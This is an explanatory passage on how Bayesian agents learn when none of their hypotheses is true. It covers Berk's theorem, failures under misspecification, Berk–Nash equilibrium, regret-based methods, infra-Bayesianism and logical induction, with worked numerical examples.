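Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads with probability 0.3 or with probability 0.7. It starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. On a logarithmic scale, each flip moves the odds up or down by ln(7/3), or 0.847:

$$\ln \frac{P(0.7 \mid \text{flips})}{P(0.3 \mid \text{flips})} = 0.847 \times (\text{heads} - \text{tails})$$

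After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80. The log odds are then about 68 from zero, and the agent favours one of its two false hypotheses by more than 10²⁹ to 1. The difference between heads and tails is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent will keep swinging from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. The swings become rarer with more flips, so someone who watched the agent for a while would probably think it had settled on one hypothesis. There is an even chance that heads and tails are never level between the 5,000th flip and the 10,000th, and the same holds between the five-millionth and the ten-millionth.

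Before the first flip, the agent gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, which is correct. Learning makes its forecasts worse. Once it is nearly certain of either hypothesis, it loses an average of 1.126 bits per flip, while someone who knew the coin was fair would lose 1. Over 10,000 flips, the agent loses about 1,200 extra bits. The guarantee still holds, since the agent's total loss is within one bit of the better hypothesis's. An agent convinced of 0.7 would also pay 65 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and lose 15 cents on average. After it next switches to 0.3, it would make the same bet on tails.

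If the coin's true bias is 0.55, the log odds rise by about 0.085 per flip on average and the agent settles on 0.7. It stops oscillating but remains overconfident forever. It also settles more slowly. After 100 flips it has a 13% chance of favouring 0.3, compared with about one in 100,000 if the true bias were 0.7. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, make the same point with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. They add that slow learning does more harm in a large class of hypotheses, where a bad one is more likely to be ahead by luck.

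### Berk's theorem

The statistician Robert Berk described the general pattern in 1966. It depends on a measure of how far a hypothesis *h* is from the true source *P*\*, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P^* \,\|\, P_h) = \sum_x P^*(x) \log_2 \frac{P^*(x)}{P_h(x)}$$

This is the average number of extra bits per observation that a forecaster loses by using *h* instead of the truth. For the coin with bias 0.55, it is 0.072 bits for the hypothesis 0.7 and 0.194 bits for the hypothesis 0.3.

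Berk's theorem says that if the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, and some technical conditions hold, the agent's probability for any region surrounding the closest hypotheses, those with the smallest divergence, tends to 1. The agent therefore settles on the closest hypothesis if there is only one, but need not settle if several are equally close. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gives an example in which the agent's beliefs never converge within the closest set, and the fair coin is another. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much larger classes, where the speed of learning depends on how rich the class is and how much prior probability lies near the closest hypotheses.

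The closest hypothesis in this sense may not be the most useful one. Suppose one hypothesis about a machine is right about everything except that it gives a probability of one in a billion to a fault that occurs 1% of the time. That single error puts it about 0.22 bits per observation from the truth. The agent will eventually favor a rival that is slightly wrong about everything but only 0.1 bits per observation from the truth. For the same reason, Jewson warns, removing one outlier from the data or slightly changing the probabilities a model gives to extreme values can lead to very different conclusions.

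An agent can reach the right answer and still misjudge how certain it should be. Suppose it measures a length with an instrument whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, but all its hypotheses assume a standard deviation of 1. Its estimate will converge on the true length, but its 95% intervals will be half as wide as they should be and will contain the true length only about 67% of the time, however many measurements it takes. As Jewson explains, the width of a Bayesian interval depends on the noise the model assumes, which may differ from the real noise when the model is misspecified.

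### Regression with half the data too easy

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) tested whether Bayesian learning is safe as long as the class contains one good approximation, as Berk's theorem might suggest. Their paper, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, is the journal version of their earlier report and uses linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics.

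In their main experiment, the output was 0.1 times the sum of four inputs, plus noise. The learner had 50 candidate inputs and did not know how many of them mattered, so it averaged over 51 models. These used no inputs, the first input, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, which was true in one condition. In the other, a fair coin flip decided whether each data point had all its inputs and its output set to exactly zero or was an ordinary point with twice the noise variance. The average variance was therefore the same in both conditions.

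The zero points lie exactly on the line the learner is supposed to find. The four-input model with the right coefficients is still the closest hypothesis in Berk's sense, and it still predicts the output better than any other in the class. The Bayesian learner did very well when the noise was constant, but with the zero points included it favoured models with far too many inputs and overestimated its accuracy. Until about the 100th data point, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 candidate inputs than with 50.

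The learner's log loss was excellent throughout, because its forecast was an average over many hypotheses, and such an average can behave differently from every hypothesis in it. The overcomplicated models made similar predictions near zero, where half the data lay, and different predictions elsewhere. Their average forecast was therefore narrow near zero and wide elsewhere, which matched the real noise pattern better than any single model could. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because fewer bits of log loss correspond to a shorter encoding of the data. Similarly, in the two-bias coin example, an even mixture of 0.3 and 0.7 forecasts a fair coin better than either hypothesis. Hypercompression could not occur in a class that contained every mixture of its own members, but for regression such a class would have to allow noise of almost any shape, which is impractical.

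Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data "evilly", and they did not prove that a learner with infinitely many inputs would never recover. Grünwald and John Langford had proved in 2007 that such a learner may never recover, but in a more artificial classification problem. The problem also affects methods that aren't Bayesian. In the 2014 report, several standard methods for choosing a model, including cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data.

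Later work makes the result harder to dismiss as a curiosity. In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019), de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues produced similar failures with logistic regression and with the Bayesian lasso, a method whose prior favours models with few inputs. They also found two real data sets on which the lasso did badly. In all these cases the learner did much better when it gave the evidence less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes.

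*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proved that once an agent's beliefs have concentrated, the weight it gives to the evidence makes almost no difference to its predictions, even under misspecification. Giving evidence less weight can therefore help a learner whose probability is still spread over many bad models, as in the regression experiments. It will not help the agent that has settled on 0.7 for a coin with a bias of 0.55, because by then any reasonable weight leads to the same false belief.

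### When actions shape the evidence

So far, the agent's beliefs have not affected the data. But an agent that acts on its beliefs affects what it sees next, so the closest hypothesis can depend on what the agent does.

Economists have studied this with a firm that doesn't know the demand for its product. Suppose the firm can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so its average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price. The firm correctly believes that average sales equal *a* − *b* × price. The true values are *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, but the firm considers only values of *a* from 33 to 40 and *b* from 3 to 3.5.

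If the firm always charges 2, its best fit is *a* = 40 and *b* = 3, which matches its sales at that price exactly. But this line also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the firm raises its price. If it always charges 10, the lines that fit its sales there all predict revenue of between 54 and 60 at the low price, so it cuts its price again. In 1991 Yaw Nyarko showed that in a case of this kind, the firm can never settle on a single price. It keeps switching because the sales it sees at each price lead it to expect more revenue from the other.

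*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes what such an agent can settle into. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given its belief, and its belief includes only the hypotheses closest to the truth, with closeness weighted towards the actions it takes more often. In one such equilibrium, our firm charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. The best fit to the resulting data is *a* = 40 and *b* = 10/3. Under that belief, both prices bring in 66.7, so the firm has no reason to prefer either.

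The firm's actual revenue also averages 66.7, so it cannot notice the error from its total revenue. It would have to compare its expected and actual sales at each price. At the high price, it expects to sell 6.7 units but sells only 2. The firm keeps trying both prices, so its false belief does not come from a lack of exploration.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the behaviour of misspecified agents converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Agents who always choose exactly the best action cannot reach some of these equilibria, but short-sighted agents can reach any of them if their choices are slightly wrong at first and become exact over time.

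Another of their examples shows how an agent can get causes wrong. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes him, then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, so the instructor's comments have no effect. But the instructor doesn't allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one. If he praises every above-average performance and criticizes the rest, the student gets worse after praise and better after criticism, by about 0.8 standard deviations on average in each case. The instructor concludes that criticism works better than praise, by about 1.6 standard deviations.

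The instructor would rather not criticize good work, but because he thinks criticism helps, he begins to criticize performances that are only slightly above average. He now praises only the best ones, and these are followed by the largest declines. If he ends up criticizing everything less than one standard deviation above average, the apparent advantage of criticism rises to 1.8, which strengthens the false belief he acted on.

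### Why good forecasts don't ensure good actions

The remaining guarantee covers only forecasts of what the agent sees. The agent that gave up on the red button too early correctly forecast the rewards it received, and its log loss did not penalize it for being wrong about red. With a bad enough prior, an agent never tries the alternative.

An agent has a routine that earns 0.1 per step and two hypotheses about what happens if it departs from that routine. Any departure earns 1 per step from then on if the world is generous, and 0 forever if it is harsh. If the agent gives the harsh world a probability of 0.95, it expects a departure to earn 0.05 per step, so it keeps to the routine. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts as long as it does, so nothing it sees can change the 0.95. If the world is generous, the agent predicts every percept perfectly but forgoes nine-tenths of the available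 reward forever.

The true world is one of this agent's hypotheses, so realizability alone doesn't guarantee good action either. Leike and Hutter made AIXI stick to a bad policy in the same way, using what Leike calls the dogmatic prior, which one can build around any computable policy. Other priors are bad too. The indifference prior makes every action look equally good to an AIXI that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the Gödel prior prevents a version of AIXI with limited computation from acting at all.

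These priors refute the conjecture that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable world. Meulemans and colleagues say that adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, alleviates the problem. In the example above, an agent using Thompson sampling would act on the generous hypothesis one time in twenty and soon find out which world it was in, although in the harsh world it would lose everything by doing so. But the theorem behind this remedy also assumes realizability, and the example of the firm with two prices shows that an agent can explore forever and still be misled. Demski and Garrabrant write that "we don't know" whether AIXI acts well when the true world is outside its class.

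### The case for a good enough hypothesis

An agent may not need a true hypothesis. Engineers build bridges with theories they know to be false, and an agent with a rich enough class of hypotheses might likewise have one that is good enough for its purpose.

For prediction, this reply is largely right, and the bound shows why. Suppose the agent with the coin considers 99 biases, from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, and gives them equal probability. If the true bias is 0.555, every hypothesis is false. But the nearest ones lose only about 0.00007 bits per flip compared with the truth, and the agent falls at most log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits, behind them. Over 10,000 flips, its expected total loss compared with the truth is less than 8 bits. An agent that had settled on 0.7 would lose about 670 bits over the same number of flips. The agent with 99 hypotheses may never settle between 0.55 and 0.56, but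 this will hardly ever matter.

The regression experiments are the best evidence that enlarging the hypothesis class doesn't always help. Doubling the number of candidate inputs did no harm when the assumption about noise was right, but when it was wrong, the larger class made the learner perform worse for longer, even though both classes contained the same good approximation. Adding hypotheses that correct the particular error helps, but an agent that doesn't know what its error is can't easily choose them. Jewson also warns that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

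Owhadi and Scovel (2013) raise a more radical objection in *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*. They proved that for any parametric Bayesian model and any amount of data, another model arbitrarily close to it can lead to the opposite conclusion. Two models can be close in their sense and still give very different probabilities to the exact data the agent observed, since any particular large data set is improbable under both. This is a worst-case result, because they proved only that a misleading model exists nearby, and an agent need not use it. But it does show that being close to the truth by some general measure isn't enough to make a hypothesis good, and that the measure has to suit the quantity the agent cares about.

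The reply is weakest when the agent has to choose actions. The firm's best line predicts total revenue correctly, and the agent with a routine makes perfect forecasts, yet both would do better to act differently. A hypothesis is good enough for choosing actions only if it is also roughly right about what the rejected alternatives would lead to. The difficulty grows when other agents respond to what this one does, because even a rich class of hypotheses may assign zero probability to how they actually behave.

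### How an agent can notice

Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the evidence, so the update depends only on how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence compared with the others. The posterior therefore doesn't show when every hypothesis predicted badly, and an agent that wants to detect misspecification has to run a separate check.

An agent can run a simple check by comparing its log loss with the loss it expected. If it is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, it expects a loss of about 881 bits over 1,000 flips, with a standard deviation of about 18. If the coin is fair, its loss will be about 1,126 bits. A gap that large is practically impossible if its hypothesis is true, so the agent can conclude that something is wrong even though it has no better hypothesis.

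A suspiciously small loss is also a warning that an agent's assumptions are false. If its prior and hypotheses are right, its averaged forecast has a probability of at most e to the power −*K* of beating a hypothesis drawn from the prior by *K* units of log loss, in natural logarithms. In the regression experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen found that the averaged forecast was far ahead of the best hypothesis after about 90 data points. Under the learner's own assumptions, a lead that large had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or less than one in ten trillion.

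Statisticians often use posterior predictive checks, in which they simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look unusual by comparison. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) proposed using such a check to choose how much weight a learner gives the evidence. But *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard linear model with normally distributed noise, this check cannot distinguish one weight from another at any sample size. So passing a check is weak evidence unless we know the check could have failed.

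A more recent test does better on the examples tried so far. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the usual Bayesian forecast with that of a second learner, which weights the hypotheses so that their mixture forecasts well. On the fair coin, this second learner would stay near an even split between 0.3 and 0.7, while the usual one would put most of its weight on one of them. To estimate how large a difference would arise by chance, the test repeats the comparison on 100 data sets simulated from the model. On three regression tasks, it rejected the model when, and only when, the model was misspecified, at all seven weights on the evidence, from 1/8 to 8.

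Jewson describes an older approach, sensitivity analysis, which repeats the inference with slightly different models and checks whether the conclusions change. It is usually informal, with the analyst trying whatever alternatives come to mind, so it can miss an error that all those alternatives share. An agent that applies sensitivity analysis to itself has the same weakness, because it can only try the models it can think of.

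## Learning methods that do without a true hypothesis

An agent that cannot represent the true model of its world can still try to do nearly as well as the best strategy on a list, or learn the regularities it can describe without committing to a model of the rest. An agent that has a good description of the world but too little time to work out its consequences can try to avoid errors that a quick calculation would expose. Researchers have developed a procedure for each of these aims.

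### Prediction with expert advice

An expert, in this setting, is any rule that recommends an action in every round, such as a forecaster, a formula or one of the agent's own false hypotheses. The learner starts by giving each expert a weight of 1. In each round it picks an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows its recommendation. It then sees how every recommendation would have turned out, as a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and changes each weight *w*:

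$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_i}$$

The number η determines how quickly bad experts lose influence. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best expert. With *N* experts, *T* rounds and the best choice of η, its expected regret has a ceiling:

$$\text{regret} \;\leq\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} \qquad \text{for } \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln N}{T}}$$

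The proof tracks the total weight of all the experts, which can never fall below the weight of the best expert. The total shrinks when the learner does badly, because this happens only when experts with much of the weight do badly. So the learner's losses can't exceed the best expert's by too much, or the total would fall below the best expert's weight. The argument makes no assumption about where the losses come from.

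With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the ceiling is 107, or about 0.01 per round. Over a million rounds, it is 1,073, or about 0.001 per round. If the loss is log loss in natural units and η is 1, this method's weights are the posterior probabilities given by Bayes' rule.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 post by Brittany Gelb, describes a sequence of coin flips that shows how much a good expert can help: heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. An agent that assumes a fixed bias will predict whichever side has come up more often, and it will be wrong for about the first third of every run. That makes about 2,700 errors in the first 8,191 flips. Suppose instead that a learner has three experts, "always heads", "always tails" and "the same as last time". The third makes at most 13 errors, so the learner can expect to make at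 most 80, even though none of its experts is based on the runs doubling in length. Without the third expert, the best one would be "always heads", which makes 2,730 errors.

The learner also needs to see how the advice it ignored would have turned out. If it sees only the result of its own action, its regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies instead of the square root of its logarithm. For a million strategies, this factor is 1,000 instead of about 4. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) calls this situation hopeless when the class of strategies is large.

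### Regret when the world reacts

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) distinguishes an oblivious environment, such as the weather, from an adaptive one, such as a stock market full of competitors. Regret compares the learner with a strategy that would have faced the same events, so it has a natural meaning only in the oblivious case.

Two shops each set a high or a low price every day. If both prices are high, each shop earns 3, and if both are low, each earns 1. If only one is low, that shop earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The rival starts high and then copies whatever our shop charged the day before. If our shop charges the low price every day for 1,000 days, it earns 5 on the first day and 1 on each day after, for a total of 1,004. Its regret is zero, because the low price was the best choice every day against the rival's actual prices. Always charging the high price would have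 earned 3,000, but with a regret of 2,000, because the rival would also have charged the high price every day, and the low price would have earned 5,000 against those prices.

According to *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), a learner that keeps its regret low in such a world "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Policy regret is a better measure here. It compares the learner's earnings with what the best fixed strategy would have earned, given the reactions it would have caused. The shop with low prices has a policy regret of 1,996.

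Policy regret is much harder to control. Suppose an agent's first action takes it through one of two doors. Behind one it earns 1 per round forever, and behind the other it earns nothing. An agent that cannot tell the doors apart will on average lose at least half of the available reward in one of the two arrangements. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* proves that when the learner sees only its own results, no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

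Learning is easier if the opponent has limited memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers opponents whose behaviour depends only on the learner's last *m* policies. If the learner keeps the same policy for *m* episodes, the opponent's response stops changing, and the learner can see how well the policy does against it. The 2012 paper uses the same idea, holding each action for a block of rounds, to get policy regret of order *T*^(2/3). Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, achieve policy regret of order √*T*, but only against opponents that have limited memory, follow a fixed rule and respond similarly to similar strategies. They prove that no learner can succeed with a reasonable amount of experience if the opponent remembers everything or changes its rule.

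### Infra-Bayesianism

Expert advice doesn't give the agent a picture of the world. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps hypotheses about the world but allows them to be incomplete. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy explained that each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. A hypothesis about a coin might be the set of all probabilities of heads between 0.3 and 0.45. The agent doesn't consider any member of the set more likely than another. It values each action by its worst expected result over the set Ψ, which Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, write as

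$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] := \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]$$

Here *f* is the agent's utility, and the agent picks the action for which this minimum is highest.

Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The corresponding set contains every distribution that gives this pattern probability 1, whatever it implies about the odd-numbered bits. Suppose the agent can bet on each bit, winning $1 if it is right and losing $1.10 if it is wrong, or abstain. Its worst expected results are as follows:

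| | Bet on 0 | Bet on 1 | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even position | +1.00 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Odd position | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |

The agent bets on 0 at every even position and abstains at every odd one. Tossing a coin to choose a bet at the odd positions would still lose 5 cents on average. Over 100 bits, the agent is certain to win $50.

This guarantee doesn't require the agent to know the true distribution. If the true distribution is in the set, an action's expected result under it is at least the minimum over the set, which is what the agent counted on. The odd bits can follow a pattern that no program could compute. A Bayesian agent with computable hypotheses would have to consider such a world impossible.

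In a later interview with Filan (2022), Kosoy argues that if an agent averages over the set and goes on as a Bayesian, its errors about the odd bits spoil what it learns about the even ones. Suppose a Bayesian starts with equal odds on two hypotheses. Under the first, every even bit is 0 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.1. Under the second, all the bits are fair coin tosses. If the even bits are in fact always 0 and the odd bits always 1, each pair of bits multiplies the odds in favour of coin tosses by 0.25/0.1, or 2.5. After 20 bits the agent favours coin tosses by about 9,500 to 1, even though all ten even bits it has seen were 0.

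#### Updating without abandoning the plan

Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in a convex set is the obvious way to update the set on new evidence, but it can lead the agent to abandon a good plan.

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1. Otherwise the agent must bet on red or black, and wins $1 if it is right. A plan to bet on black wins with any black or yellow ball, so its chance of winning is exactly 2/3. A plan to bet on red might have a chance of only 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black. Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates the distribution for each possible urn separately, its worst case for black is an urn with no black balls, where the probability of winning is 0. Its worst case for red is still 1/3, so it switches to red.

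Kosoy and Appel avoid this by storing two more numbers with each distribution. One is the probability that the distribution gave to the evidence, and the other is what the agent would have expected to earn from the cases the evidence has ruled out. If the urn had no black balls, yellow balls would have paid the agent 60 times out of 90. When these expected earnings are included, black still scores 2/3 for every possible urn, so the agent keeps to its plan.

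#### Learning which set is true

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many hypotheses, each a set of possible worlds. One set might contain the worlds in which the even bits are all 0, and another the worlds in which they alternate. The agent can give each set a prior probability, take the worst case within each and average the results.

Appel and Kosoy study how fast such an agent can learn. In each round the agent chooses an action, and nature picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action. Nature's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret over *T* rounds is the amount by which its total reward falls short of *T* times the best worst-case reward per round under the true hypothesis. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since a vague one may contain a precise one. An agent with low regret does at least about as well as the most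 favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

This measure also leads the shop to a sensible choice, provided the agent treats a whole plan as one action, as Appel and Kosoy allow. If a hypothesis says that the rival copies the shop's price from the day before, but leaves the rival's first-day price open, charging the high price for 100 days earns at least 297, while charging the low price guarantees only 100. An agent that chose one day at a time, with no idea what the rival would do, would still pick the low price, because it earns at least 1 that day and the high price could earn 0.

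Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gave the first regret bounds, for hypotheses that consist of linear equations about average outcomes. Regret grows roughly as √*T*, and Appel and Kosoy reduced its dependence on the dimension *Z* of the hypothesis class from *Z*² to *Z*. For worlds with *S* states and *A* actions, in which the agent plays *T* episodes of *H* steps each, they also proved a bound of *H*√(*S*³*AT*), ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as *T* to the power 2/3. However, Kosoy found that partial hypotheses in the form of an inequality, such as "this action's average reward is at least 0.7", often have poor bounds.

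Appel and Kosoy's learner gets its forecasts from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if that hypothesis is true and the forecasts contradict it. Another bettor profits whenever the forecasts are too optimistic about reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor who kept profiting would eventually need to hold more than that total, so the forecasts cannot keep being wrong in a way that any bettor could exploit. This works even when none of the hypotheses is an exact model of the world, but it can take an impractical amount of computation.

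Kosoy and Pathak found a case that a computer can handle in reasonable time. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connects the action to the average outcome. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible and plays the action with the best worst case within that region. If the average of the actual outcomes falls outside the region, the learner enlarges it. Only a few enlargements are needed because each one increases the region's volume by a constant factor, and the learner never has to learn about outcomes that do not occur. For a learner that checks its region only after blocks of fixed length, Kosoy and Pathak proved a regret of order *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of rounds. The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √*T*, which is the best possible rate apart from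 logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, this reduces the regret from roughly 10,000 to 1,000.

Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex, the shape of the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, even finding the best action under a known hypothesis is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists. In another example, planning is easy but learning is still hard. An agent may therefore have no practical way to achieve the performance that the theory guarantees.

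#### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that always prepares for the worst may give up most of the reward available to it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple infra-Bayesian agent and measured this effect. The agent chose between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. Safe worlds had only these rewards, while in risky worlds the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put safe and risky worlds in one set, while a Bayesian agent gave risky worlds a prior probability.

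| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian's prior for risky | Bayesian's median regret | Infra-Bayesian's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Caution saved the infra-Bayesian agent from heavy losses when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong, but increased its regret when the world was safe. Its regret of 39.6 in the safe world equals 99 pulls of the worse arm, at 0.4 each. Its advantage in the second row depends on the Bayesian agent having an extreme prior. The reported losses imply that the arm that is better in a safe world gains 0.4 per pull there and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian agent that knew which arm was which would avoid that arm if it considered risky worlds more than 4% likely.

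The pessimism also depends on how the designer builds the sets. If safe and risky worlds were separate hypotheses with their own prior probabilities, the infra-Bayesian agent would weigh them as a Bayesian does. A hypothesis in which disaster follows every action lowers the value of all actions equally, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. But the designer still has to decide what to leave open, and a poor decision increases regret. In the tests by Aryal and colleagues, needless caution added about 39 to the median regret, while the badly wrong prior added 600.

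Worst-case choice is most clearly justified when somebody is choosing against the agent. In Gelb's post, an opponent who knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of a yes, offers a bet on one of them that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. The opponent can also predict how the agent will answer. A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question is independent of his answers expects to profit. He loses 47.5 cents per bet on average, because the opponent picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three times in four. An infra-Bayesian who makes no assumption about how the opponent chooses refuses to bet.

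There are other rules for choosing with convex sets, and Kyburg (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, reports no consensus among those who use such sets. He calls Isaac Levi's rule the leading contender. It permits any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. At the odd positions in the bit example, Levi's rule permits both bets as well as abstaining, so it doesn't settle the choice, and an agent following it could lose every time. Taking the worst case is less flexible, but because of it a partly true hypothesis is enough for a guarantee.

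### Logical induction

The methods so far assume that an agent can work out what its experts or hypotheses imply. But an agent that knows the laws of its world and has not done the calculations faces logical uncertainty, which it can reduce by thinking, without new observations.

Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. 1 + 1 = 2 implies every truth of arithmetic, in the sense that none of them can be false while it is true, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the far digits of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2.

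No program can calculate a probability for every sentence of arithmetic, obey all the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1, however fast the computer. If one could, we could use it to go through the sentences one by one and accept each sentence or its negation, whichever was more probable given those already accepted. The accepted sentences would always have a joint probability above zero, so they could never contradict a theorem or each other. We would then have a program that answers every question of arithmetic consistently, and Gödel and Rosser proved in the 1930s that no such program exists.

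The agent's probabilities therefore have to change as it finds proofs. If it starts with computable probabilities and applies Bayes' rule to each new theorem, its beliefs can swing forever. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence A. There is always some theorem B that the agent has not yet proved and considers at most 50% likely if A is true. Otherwise its probabilities would separate all theorems from all refutable sentences, which no program can do. Because B is a theorem, so is "if A, then B". When the agent learns this, it rules out the cases where A is true and B is false. This removes at least half of the probability it gave to A and none of the probability it gave to not-A, so the odds of A at least halve. Ten theorems of this form can turn even odds into 1 to 1,024. Theorems of the form "if not A, then B" can then raise the odds again. Whoever chooses the order of the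 proofs can repeat this indefinitely, even though the agent sees only theorems and updates on them correctly.

#### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. Every day a slow deductive process publishes more theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might publish all those with proofs of at most *n* characters. Traders use the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to produce its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

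One simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. Shares in the two always have the same value, so the trader buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive. If the prices stayed different, it could make unlimited money without risk. Other traders look for subtler patterns.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. These gains and losses are calculated each day by valuing the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that basic logic and the published theorems still allow. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets this criterion. Classical arguments for probability theory require that no bookmaker can construct a set of bets that is sure to win money from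 the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a bookmaker can do this by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't, so an agent must be logically omniscient to meet the classical requirement. Their criterion considers only bookmakers with limited computing time.

"Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists. Its algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. It can find such prices because the traders' orders must change continuously as prices change. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was not would profit at every price. If its orders change continuously, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

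#### Far digits of pi and future beliefs

Suppose nobody has a fast way to predict the distant digits of pi, and 7 appears among them about a tenth of the time. If the market kept pricing "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share, wait until the deductive process had settled that digit and then sell another. It would receive 15 cents each time and pay out a dollar one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents. A thousand sales would earn about $50, and the profit would keep growing with further sales. This would exploit the market, so the prices for later and later digits have to approach 10 cents. Each individual price still goes to 0 or 100 cents once the digit is known.

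*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) derives many other properties from the same criterion. A logical inductor's prices come to follow patterns among theorems before the proofs appear, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. With unlimited computing time, a logical inductor predicts sequences at least as well as Solomonoff's method, apart from a constant.

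The self-trust theorem concerns the market's own later prices. If φ is a sentence, *n* is today and *m* is a much later day, the theorem implies roughly that

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \;\gtrsim\; p$$

The agent considers φ at least about 80% likely today, on the assumption that it will later consider φ more than 80% likely. If today's price for φ on that assumption were only 60 cents, a trader could agree to buy at 60 cents if the later price exceeded 80 cents, and then sell for more than 80 cents.

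Taken literally, the formula leads to a paradox. Let φ be the sentence "on day *m*, my price is at most 80 cents". If the price is above 80, φ is certainly false, so the agent should give it a probability of 0 on that assumption, not 80%. The actual theorem lets the agent trust its future beliefs without this paradox by replacing the sharp condition "above 80" with one that changes gradually over a narrow range of prices. The theorem holds only as *n* grows, and it concerns later prices in the same market, so it doesn't by itself justify trusting a successor of a different design.

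#### Why nobody runs one

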